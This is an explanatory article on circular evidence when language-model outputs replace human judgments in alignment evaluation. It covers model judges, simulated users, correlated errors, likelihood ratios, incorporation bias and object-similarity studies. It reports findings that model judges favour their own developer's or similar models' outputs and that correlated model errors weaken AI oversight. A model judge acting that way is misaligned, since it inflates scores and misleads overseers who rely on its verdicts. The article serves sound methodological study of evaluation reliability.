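# Circular evidence when model outputs stand in for human judgment in alignment research

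## What it means for a model to stand in for people

Alignment researchers study whether AI systems behave as people want them to. Much of their evidence comes from comparing a system's answers, ratings or concepts with those of people. Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, so since about 2023 researchers have often generated substitutes with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to predict text. They then judge one model by how closely it matches the output of another. This sometimes works well, but the evidence is circular when the two models agree for reasons that have nothing to do with people and researchers treat the agreement as a finding about people.

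Suppose a laboratory has built an assistant and wants to know whether its answers match what people prefer. The staff collect 1,000 questions with two possible answers each and record which answer the assistant gives. A panel of people would need weeks to judge them, so the staff ask another language model to pick the answer that most people would prefer. The two models agree on 900 questions, and the laboratory announces that its assistant matches human preferences 90% of the time.

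The case has three parties: the people whose preferences are at issue, the stand-in model whose output the laboratory used in place of data from people, and the tested model, here the assistant, about which the laboratory makes its claim. The laboratory measured the link between the tested model and the stand-in and got 90%. It assumed the link between the stand-in and people. Its announcement is about the link between the tested model and people, which nobody measured because no data was collected from people.

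How much of the 90% carries over to people depends partly on how often the stand-in is wrong and on which questions. If both models lean towards longer answers, but people prefer the short one on some questions, the stand-in will be wrong about those questions and the laboratory will count the assistant's longer answers as successes. These are shared errors, meaning that both models depart from human answers in the same way, and the more of them there are, the better the assistant looks.

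In practice, models can agree with one another more than they agree with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that 42 models and human raters gave to the same texts in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the models agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58 to 66% as high as people's agreement with one another. Most of this gap disappeared on the one criterion that had a verifiable answer. The laboratory's claim is about preferences, which are subjective.

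At least one large project has measured both how well a model agrees with experts and how well experts agree with one another. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and the researchers trained a grading model, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. A verdict counts as 1 if it favours the model's work, 0 if it favours the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them. The grading model's agreement with experts averaged 65.7%, which is respectable given that experts' agreement with one another averaged 70.8%. But the grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, which come from the same developer as the grader. Patwardhan and colleagues connect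 this with evidence that models often favour their own responses. Part of the drop may have another cause, since experts also agreed less with one another about stronger models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. The researchers do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts, and they needed the experts' verdicts to find this weakness.

### How developers train a language model

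Why would two models make the same mistakes about people? Much of the answer lies in how developers make them. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, divides the work into stages. In pretraining, developers start from a network with random parameters and give it enormous amounts of text, up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the developers' software adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Formally, training raises the sum

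L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where U is the text, uᵢ its i-th token, k the number of earlier tokens in view and Θ the parameters. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies the right answers.

Most of the text a model is trained on comes from web pages and books written by people, which is the main reason to expect its guesses about people to be any good. But internet text records what people say online, which can differ from what they do (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*).

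A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers finetune it on a smaller set of requests paired with good answers, some from people and some from larger models. The next step, preference tuning, uses preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those comparisons. The reward model then stands in for people during training, as developers adjust the language model until its answers earn high predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons.

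This stage can involve no people at all. Human comparisons are a bottleneck, and van Duijn and colleagues note that developers increasingly have a stronger model supply the preferences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the DPO data for the open model Olmo 3 into three parts. In 125,000 pairs, the preferred answer is simply the one from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one is from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from the outputs of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 are synthetic multi-turn conversations.

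If an assistant learned from GPT-4.1's choices and the laboratory then tests it with GPT-4.1 as the stand-in for people, high agreement between the two may show little more than that the training worked. Relatedness means a link between two models that makes shared errors likely. They may be the same model, one may have learned from the other's output, or they may belong to the same family. Models from rival companies are less closely related, but they were also trained on much of the same web text. Preference tuning can also make a model less like ordinary people. Developers tune assistants to be positive and accommodating, and Anthis and colleagues observe that these traits may make an assistant worse at imitating a typical person, who is often neither.

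### The roles a stand-in can take

Picking the preferred answer is one job among several that researchers have handed to models.

- As a source of concepts, a model supplies ratings or groupings from which researchers infer how people understand things. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) examines model-made ratings of metaphors as a replacement for the human ratings with which psychologists choose their material.
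- As an annotator, it labels material that people would otherwise have to read. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, had three models answer four yes-or-no questions about each of 14,171 research papers.
- As a participant, it answers a survey or takes part in an experiment. In a common method that Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, researchers prompt the model with an age, a gender and an education, describe the experimental condition, and ask how such a person would respond.
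- As a user, it keeps up one side of a conversation while researchers test an assistant on the other. In the customer-service test τ-bench, a model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order.
- As a judge, it scores or compares the output of other models, as the GDPval grader does.

One model can fill two of these roles at once. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, note that simulated users both produce the customer's side of the conversation and rate the assistant afterwards. They had 451 people play the customer on 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 models. The models were more cooperative than the people, which inflated the assistant's success rate, and they also rated the assistant more positively than the people did.

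Results can also depend on which model stands in for people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an assistant's success rate on the retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The success rate therefore partly measures the simulated customer as well as the assistant.

### Why researchers use stand-ins

Researchers usually have practical reasons for replacing human participants with models. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviews sixteen proposals for doing so, three of them commercial products. Fourteen cite speed and scale, eight cite cost, eight cite the prospect of more diverse data, and six cite sparing people harm, for instance from disturbing material. One proposal puts the price of using models at about a thirtieth of that of MTurk, a standard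 online platform for recruiting participants. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) lists the "Surrogate" among four roles that scientists imagine for AI, and quotes others on the appeal of a respondent that can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue. Hullman and colleagues add the motive of studying groups that are hard to reach, such as elites and small minorities.

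Some judgments also require expertise that most people lack. GDPval needed graders from the relevant occupation, and each comparison took them over an hour on average. Testing one model on 220 tasks, with three attempts per task and three graders per attempt, takes 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. Few laboratories can pay for that each time they change a model, and the cost rises as systems take on longer and more specialised work.

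Stand-ins save money, and some also predict people well. Anthis and colleagues cite a test on 70 preregistered experiments in which GPT-4's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in average treatment effects, after adjustment for measurement error. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 annotated conversations about maths tutoring and document writing, and found a rank correlation of 0.7 between human ratings of assistants and those of simulated users with detailed profiles. Yang and colleagues had people label 110 of the papers in their study. The models' combined answers matched the human labels on 75% to 95% of papers, depending on the question, and two human readers matched each other on 80% to 92%. Human data also have faults, because respondents tire, decline to answer or say what sounds good. The realistic alternative to 10,000 model labels is often a hundred human labels, or none.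 *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports that in information retrieval, the study of search systems, models have agreed with human assessors closely enough that some researchers suggest human judges may no longer be necessary.

Agnew and colleagues object that people who take part in research gain some say over the technology, which even a perfect prediction of their answers would not give them. This objection is serious for anyone who claims to have consulted the public. It does not settle whether a given stand-in predicts people correctly. The evidence above is encouraging on that question for particular tasks, all of them tasks where somebody had collected human answers for comparison.

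### Three uses of a stand-in

The harm a stand-in's errors do depends on how researchers use its output. One use is generating hypotheses. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) tests draft survey questions on simulated respondents and examines the models' reasoning for signs that different demographic groups would understand a question differently. People answer the real survey later. If the stand-in was wrong, the researchers have wasted some effort or missed a flaw, but they have not yet made any claim about people based on its output. Anthis and colleagues consider models ready for cautious use of this kind, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. Hullman and colleagues are stricter about the opposite order, validate-then-simulate, in which researchers treat a match with people in one setting as grounds for simulating them in another.

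Researchers may also use the output to train a model, as the developers of Olmo 3 did. Bad training data make a worse model, but people can still judge the finished assistant, whatever data went into it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how the choice of simulated user in training affects an assistant's ability to work with people. In search, according to *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, human assessors also find that results improve when a model judge reorders them.

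Circular validation is a risk only in the remaining use, where the stand-in's output is the evidence for a claim about people. It is a test of a model against people in which the stand-in can agree with the model for reasons unrelated to people. In this use, the stand-in's answers replace the human answers that could have exposed a mistake. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives the example of BM25, a classic method of ranking documents by keywords. If the relevant documents are defined as the top 20 that BM25 returns, BM25 gets a perfect score, but that score doesn't measure whether the documents are what searchers need.

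The laboratory's 90% belongs to this last use, and would do so even if the same stand-in had served well in training. Prior use in training would make the figure weaker evidence. A model judge may match human assessors on one year's systems, then begin to reward resemblance to itself once developers build its signal into their next systems. The scores may show no sign of this. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* describes the typical symptom as clean, confident, high numbers.

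Many published evaluations use a model judge without checking it against human judgment. Among the 3,334 papers on text generation that Yang and colleagues analysed, the share using a model judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. In 2025, 43% of papers used human evaluation, and only 16% explicitly compared the model judge with human evaluators.

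## When agreement with a stand-in is evidence about people

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (§265), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its story is true. The copies agree, but the buyer learns nothing more about the story. Wittgenstein was writing about memory, where checking a remembered train time against a mental image of the timetable confirms nothing unless something else can test the image. As *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* renders the passage, justification "consists in appealing to something independent".

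Asking a stand-in the same question twice is of minor use because it shows only whether the stand-in answers consistently. Another company's model would be a better check, unless both models learned their answers from the same source. A laboratory that switches models therefore needs to know how much the two have in common.

People use the word "circular" for two faults. An argument begs the question when its conclusion is one of its premises, as it would if the laboratory defined "what people prefer" as whatever the stand-in picks. The second fault is more common, and researchers commit it when they rely on a source whose reliability is in question. Epistemologists call this bootstrapping, and their standard example comes from Jonathan Vogel (2000). In it, Roxanne has never checked her fuel gauge. On the first day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge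 was right. She does the same for nine more days, counts ten correct readings out of ten, and concludes that the gauge is reliable. She never used "the gauge is reliable" as a premise, but she compared the gauge only with beliefs that came from it.

Philosophers disagree about what went wrong. Kallestrup explains in *Bootstrap and rollback* that reliabilists think a reliable process can produce knowledge even if the knower doesn't already know that it is reliable. Vogel and Stewart Cohen argued that this view lets Roxanne's procedure produce knowledge too. Some philosophers have tried to accept that result, unsuccessfully in Kallestrup's view. *Easy knowledge*, a reply to Cohen, questions whether the case as Cohen presents it is possible. For testing models, the useful diagnosis is that Roxanne's check could not have failed, because she would also have recorded ten matches with a gauge stuck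 at "half".

### The likelihood-ratio test

Statisticians can put this diagnosis as a ratio:

LR = P(agreement | the model matches people) / P(agreement | the model does not match people)

Multiplying the prior odds that the model matches people by this likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing the agreement. Agreement supports the claim only if the ratio is above 1, meaning that agreement is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For Roxanne both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and her ten days do not change the odds.

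Circular validation therefore comes in degrees. Testing a model against its own earlier answers is fully circular, because the model will agree with them whatever people think. When a stand-in shares some of the tested model's errors but also partly tracks people, the ratio can stay above 1, though the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The ratio can even fall below 1, because very high agreement can be evidence that the model does not match people's judgments.

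Yes/no questions show how. Let s be the share of questions on which the stand-in departs from people, t the share on which the tested model does, and j the share on which both do. With only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer, so

agreement between the models = 1 − s − t + 2j

Suppose each model matches people on 85% of questions, so s and t are both 15%. How often the two models agree with each other then depends only on j.

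| How the errors fall | Both wrong (j) | Agreement between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same question | 0% | 70% |
| Independently | 2.25% | 74.5% |
| Half of each model's errors shared | 7.5% | 85% |
| All errors shared | 15% | 100% |

The two models are equally good in every row. The ones that agree most are simply the ones that make the same mistakes.

Now return to the laboratory whose assistant agreed with the stand-in on 90% of questions, and suppose the stand-in matches people on 85%. An assistant that matched people on every question would agree with this stand-in only 85% of the time. The assistant did better than a perfect one could, which is possible only if it shares some of the stand-in's errors. How well does it match people? Rearranging the formula gives

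1 − t = agreement + s − 2j

and the answer can lie anywhere from 75% to 95%. At 95%, the assistant makes only errors that the stand-in also makes. At 75%, it makes all of the stand-in's errors and adds others of its own. Both assistants would produce exactly 90% agreement, so the result cannot favour one over the other. With independent errors, the better assistant would agree with the stand-in on 81.5% of questions and the worse one on 67.5%, and a thousand questions would easily tell them apart.

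### The same problem with scores

Many studies compare ratings and report correlations. Let a be the correlation between the stand-in's scores and people's, b the correlation between the tested model's scores and the stand-in's, and c the correlation that the researchers want, between the tested model and people. The three are linked by

c = ab + r√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the partial correlation between the model's scores and people's scores, calculated after subtracting from each what the stand-in's scores predict. Since r must lie between −1 and 1, c must lie within ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

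When a and b are both 0.8, which many researchers would report as good results, c can be anything from 0.28 to 1. If the tested model is just a noisy copy of the stand-in, r is 0 and c is 0.64. If people are the only thing linking the two models, b equals ac, so c is 1. A researcher who assumes the models' errors are unrelated would therefore interpret the same two figures as a perfect match with people. When a and b are both 0.7, c can be anything from −0.02 to 1, so the tested model could be unrelated to people. The bound guarantees a positive c only when a² + b² is greater than 1.

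As b rises towards 1, the range narrows, and at b = 1 it contains only the value a. Even perfect agreement with the stand-in therefore shows only that the tested model matches people as well as the stand-in does. The laboratory knows how well that is only if somebody validated the stand-in earlier, and the new test adds nothing to that validation.

### How often models share errors

The formulas don't show how large the overlap in errors is in practice. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to examine questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures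 were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options would mislead anyone. But the overlap was also larger for pairs from the same company or with the same architecture, and it grew with the models' accuracy even after the researchers controlled for shared company and architecture.

They then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked some of their correct answers as wrong.

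More accurate models agree more even if their errors are independent, so a fair measure has to subtract that part. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a formula called error consistency:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and "expected" is that share if their errors are independent. For two models at 85% accuracy, the expected share is the 74.5% from the table, so an observed 90% gives k ≈ 0.61. The researchers' measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigned to each option. They used it to compare each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. In a separate experiment,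 nine model judges marked free-text answers without an answer key and gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Most of these questions have a factual answer. In an alignment test, an error is a departure from human judgment, and models share these errors too. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and labelled 450 of the pairs by hand. The deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies.

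Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had unusually good human data to work with. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had labelled. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average. A standard formula from survey sampling turns this into a number of independent votes, where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation:

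effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three datasets Kohli used. Differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of the models' shortfall, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair.

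Kohli's figures also allow an estimate of the likelihood ratio for unanimity. The models' majority verdict matched the human majority on 72% of items, or odds of about 2.6 to 1. Where all nine models agreed, it matched on 90.9%, or 10 to 1. Unanimity was therefore about four times as likely when the verdict was right as when it was wrong. That is evidence, but if the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, or odds of roughly 5,000 to 1.

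Models can also agree with one another more than with people on tasks that have no correct answer. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, used passages that people had highlighted in 120 web documents for their own purposes, and asked 18 models to rank the sentences of each document by importance. After correcting for sentence position and length, they found that a typical pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did. Newer models agreed more with one another: two models from 2026 scored 0.178 on the corrected measure, compared with 0.056 for two from 2024. Their agreement with readers also rose, but it levelled off at about 0.04, which is how much readers agree with one another. The gap between agreement among models and agreement among readers halves when the models' sentences are selected the same way as the readers'.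 *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked eight models whether an argument would change their belief. Their answers barely matched people's (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.08 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect), but the models agreed with one another considerably more.

A stand-in of a different design may still share other models' errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, which writes no text and only assigns probabilities to a fixed list of verdicts. In the 84 cases on graded scales where Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human label, three ordinary model judges repeated its verdict 96% of the time, against about 50% expected from independent errors. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the labels, because the human raters had disagreed among themselves on most of the items that several of them had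 rated. The raters may also have followed conventions that the models' instructions left out.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied recent frontier models choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of a frontier judge and a small open model correlated at only 0.07, but the small model was much less accurate. Wrong labels may explain some of the correlation among the frontier models, because a wrong label makes every accurate judge appear to err at once. The pairs come from the second version of the RewardBench test, which Kohli avoided because models had supplied some of its reference answers. But the correlation was just as high, at 0.60, on a second dataset about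 safety.

Label mistakes do not fully explain why models make similar errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, and their errors correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of extreme items. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. Similar training text and the wording of the questions are still possible explanations, and the data cannot separate them.

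Agreement between models is still useful in some settings. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a vote among separately trained models can pick correct solutions to reasoning problems better than process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of a solution. According to its analysis, this depends on the models' errors being uncorrelated. Numerical problems help because they have many possible wrong answers, so two careless solvers will rarely give the same one. When a question has only two options, solvers who get it wrong always agree. Even with more options, many models may choose the same tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

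### Contaminated criteria and incorporation bias

Personnel psychologists and medical researchers dealt with the same problem before language models existed. To validate a hiring test, an employer compares applicants' scores with a criterion, such as later job performance. If a manager knows who scored well and rates those employees more generously, the test will seem to predict performance. Psychologists call this criterion contamination, and Simply Psychology's *Criterion Validity* recommends hiding test scores from whoever rates performance. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, warns that conclusions based on a faulty criterion may mislead the people who rely on them. Testing an assistant with the same stand-in that supplied its training preferences also contaminates the criterion, a problem known as preference leakage.

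Medicine has a closer parallel. A diagnostic study compares a new test, the index test, with a reference standard used to determine who has the disease. If the index test is part of the reference standard, the study has incorporation bias and, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, will overestimate the test's accuracy. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study of whether hand x-rays predict surgery on a broken finger. Surgeons look at the x-rays when they decide whether to operate, so the x-rays help to produce the outcome they are supposed to predict. The three police studies it examines had the same flaw, since a field sobriety test served as both the test and the standard for impairment. Such designs are common; *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a blood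 test for infection in newborns, and 10 of them compared the blood test with another test that was part of the reference standard.

Using a different product of the same kind does not solve the problem. Doctors diagnose heart attacks partly by measuring troponin, a protein in the blood, and researchers who evaluate a new troponin test usually compare it with a diagnosis made using another manufacturer's test. First10EM's *Incorporation bias*, a guide for emergency physicians, still counts this as incorporation bias. A laboratory that checks one company's AI model against another's has a similar problem.

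A study can overstate an index test's accuracy even when the test is not part of the reference, if the two tend to miss the same patients. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example. Of 100 people with typhoid, the reference test finds 50 and the index test finds 80. If the two detect patients independently, the index test finds 40 of the reference's 50, and the study correctly reports that it detects 80% of cases. If their results correlate at 0.4 among people with typhoid, the index test finds 48 of the 50 and appears to detect 96% of cases, although it still detects only 80%.

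Errors in a reference can also make a good test look worse. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* notes that reference errors unrelated to the test's own usually lower its apparent accuracy, while strongly correlated ones raise it. Likewise, the 85% stand-in underrates an assistant whose errors are independent of its own and overrates one that shares them. Comparisons between two tests are less prone to this bias. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference in detection rates was badly biased only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. A laboratory may create that situation when it uses a judge from its own model family to compare its assistant with a competitor's.

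Medical statisticians have formulas to correct for an imperfect reference, but many assume that the test's errors are independent of the reference's. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tried several formulas on simulated tests whose errors were correlated with the reference's, and all the formulas performed poorly.

### Whether calibration can break the circle

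*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that when one language model evaluates another, the justification is circular by construction, and that neither a better judge nor calibration can fix it.

The paper's argument concerns software agents that call other programs as tools. An agent might ask a "risk expert" tool whether a task is dangerous. If the tool is another language model, its reply is a guess, but the agent's software records it as an observation, just as it would a database entry. The guess gains authority by passing through a trusted interface, which the paper calls semantic laundering. The paper defines a claim's warrant as the observations behind it and the inference rules that lead from them to the claim. Only new observations or new validated rules can strengthen that warrant, and a model's output is neither,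 however good the model is.

They use this to derive a theorem of "inevitable self-licensing". The theorem assumes that the system treats all model outputs as the same type of statement, accepts tool results as observations whatever their origin, and uses these results to decide which claims to assert. Under these assumptions, a model's claims help to certify other claims of the same kind. This describes the laboratory that reported 90% agreement without asking any people. It also explains why buying a stronger stand-in would not have been enough.

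The conclusion about calibration does not follow. Suppose Roxanne drains her tank, adds ten litres at a time from a measured can and writes down what the gauge shows. The gauge is the same, but she now has independent observations of its errors and can use its readings without arguing in a circle. Researchers can check a stand-in the same way by collecting human answers to a random sample of questions. Those answers count as new observations under Romanchuk and Bondar's own definition. The researchers then use sampling theory to get from the stand-in's output to an estimate about people, and Romanchuk and Bondar accept mathematical derivations as validated rules. Their theorem is also limited to systems that don't distinguish observations from generated statements, and a researcher who treats the stand-in's output as a reading with a known error rate does distinguish them.

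The error rate measured on a sample of questions is valid for questions of that kind, however the model produces its answers. It may not apply to other kinds. A fuel gauge responds physically to fuel, but a model has no contact with the people whose answers it predicts. It is linked to them through its training data, and that link may be reliable for some kinds of questions and not others.

Calibrating the stand-in alone is not enough, because the 85% in the earlier example was consistent with the assistant matching people on anywhere between 75% and 95% of questions. The missing quantity is j, the share of questions on which both models differ from people, which depends on the particular pair of models. Kim and colleagues therefore advise calibrating every combination of model and judge on ground-truth data. For the laboratory, this means having people answer a random sample of the questions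 that the assistant and the stand-in answered. The laboratory can then estimate the assistant's match with people directly from the sample, and can use statistical correction to combine the sample with the stand-in's labels on the remaining questions. It will need to estimate j again when the assistant changes.

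## Similarity judgments by models as evidence about human concepts

An assistant told to keep dangerous objects away from children has to group objects roughly as people do. Cognitive scientists have long studied how people group things by having them judge which ones are alike. Models can now answer the same questions, so researchers can run the same experiment on people and models and compare the results.

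### From odd-one-out choices to a map of concepts

In the triplet task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one that is least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), which presents a method for analysing such choices, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair, perhaps because both are manufactured. If a shirt replaces the flamingo, the car becomes the odd one out, so the third object sets the context for comparing the other two.

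The main human dataset comes from Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. They collected 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. Those objects can form 1.06 billion triplets, so the data cover only about 0.44% of them, and a statistical model has to fill in the rest. It gives each object a weight of zero or more on each of several dozen dimensions. The similarity of two objects, written xᵢ·xⱼ, is the sum of the products of their weights, and the probability that a participant finds i and j the most similar pair in a triplet is

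P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Suppose there were only two dimensions, "animal" and "manufactured". The flamingo has a weight of 2 on "animal", the suit and the car have weights of 1 and 1.5 on "manufactured", and all other weights are zero. The similarity is then 1.5 for the suit and the car and 0 for the other two pairs, so the model predicts that 69% of people will pick the flamingo. In practice, nobody names the dimensions in advance. Software adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. For the human data, this produced 66 dimensions, many of them easy to recognise, such as one for animals and one for desserts.

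The resulting map predicts 64.1% of the human choices that Hebart and colleagues left out of the fitting, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It could not do much better, because people often disagree about the odd one out. This disagreement limits the accuracy expected of any model to between 67% and 69%, a limit called the noise ceiling. When the same person saw a triplet twice, the ceiling rose to 86%. Some participants may have remembered their first answer, since the repeat came about 20 questions later, but the gap suggests that people also differ from one another in stable ways, which the map averages out.

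### Putting the human questions to models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues gave two models the same 4.7 million triplets. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 the name and a short description of each object, and gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the pictures. They then fitted a map to each model's choices and kept 66 dimensions, to match the human map. They concluded that the models' concepts are not identical to human ones but share fundamental similarities. Some of their results depend more on human data than others.

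| Result (ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini) | What the researchers compared it with | Data from people |
|---|---|---|
| The map predicts 56.7% and 63.4% of held-out choices | The same model's choices | None |
| Most dimensions reappear when the fitting starts afresh | Other maps of the same model | None |
| The map places 83.4% and 78.3% of objects in the right category | 18 categories in the THINGS database | Category labels |
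| 31 and 42 of the 66 dimensions correlate above 0.4 with a human dimension | The map of human choices | 4.7 million choices |
| One label describes 60 and 57 of the 66 dimensions | The researchers' own reading of the dimensions | No outside participants |
| The map resembles patterns of brain activity | Brain scans of four people | Scans, linked to the map by another model |

The first two results show that a model's choices follow a regular pattern, which could equally be true of a model with concepts unlike ours. Du and colleagues also express the first result as 87% and 86% of the noise ceiling, but they calculated that ceiling by asking the same model the same questions repeatedly.

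The comparison of dimensions is a real test, and the models partly failed it. The human map has separate dimensions for red and black, but neither model's map does, even though Gemini was given the pictures. If the researchers had tested ChatGPT-3.5 against Gemini's choices instead of human ones, they would have counted this shared gap as agreement.

To name each dimension, ten of the researchers looked at the objects with the highest weights on it and wrote one or two words, which the lead authors used to choose a label. A later Gemini model, from the same family as one of the models under study, also supplied labels. Labels make the dimensions easier to discuss, but they do not establish that a model grouped the objects because of the property named in the label. The same problem arises when researchers use models to explain the internal features of other models.

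The brain comparison is indirect, because the people in the scanner had looked at photographs that neither model had judged. The researchers therefore used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to predict where each photograph would fall on the 66 dimensions of each map. CLIP is itself good at predicting human similarity judgments, so using it this way could improve any map's score. It cannot explain the whole result, because the Gemini map matched activity in several brain regions better than CLIP did on its own. On one measure, the ChatGPT-3.5 map reached about 60% of the human map's score and the Gemini map 85%. On another, the figures were 90% and nearly 100%, and there the shared CLIP features may partly explain why the models' scores were so close to the human map's.

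Du and colleagues' central claim therefore rests on human data. The researchers have also published the models' choices and recommend them as a benchmark for AI models, and the risk lies in how others use them. A new model that scores well on that benchmark resembles ChatGPT-3.5 or Gemini, but whether it resembles people remains unknown. The human choices are public too, and were not especially expensive to collect. Participants received 10 cents for every 20 judgments, or about $27,600 in total. Using models is not always cheap, and cost limited the researchers to 2,171 choices from GPT-4.

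### Training on a teacher's labels, testing on people

Human choices can also be the starting point for a much larger synthetic dataset. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) began with SigLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They fitted a linear transformation of its internal representations to the human THINGS choices, which raised its accuracy in predicting those choices from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling they put at 66.67%. This adjusted model, the teacher, then labelled ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs. The researchers used this labelled set, AligNet, to train other vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

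Testing the students on more of the teacher's labels would have been circular, since a perfect copy of the teacher would score 100% whether or not the labels matched human answers. The triplets would have made the test more circular, because they also depended on the teacher. The researchers had sorted the photographs into 500 clusters according to the teacher's representations, and built each triplet from two photographs in one cluster and one in another.

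The researchers instead tested the student models against human judgments. For a new dataset called Levels, 473 participants judged triplets of images, with five people answering each one. The researchers drew the triplets from 717 categories in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so the teacher model had no part in choosing them. The photographs still came from ImageNet, so Levels does not test the students on a new kind of image. A model also influenced which participants were included. The researchers chose 16 attention checks partly because a model had answered them with high confidence, and they excluded 19 people who missed too many. This probably made little difference, because pilot participants had agreed unanimously on those questions.

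| Type of triplet | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: three different categories | 36.09–57.38% | 65.70–68.56% | 61.92% |
| Fine: three items from one category | 46.04–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 65.92% |
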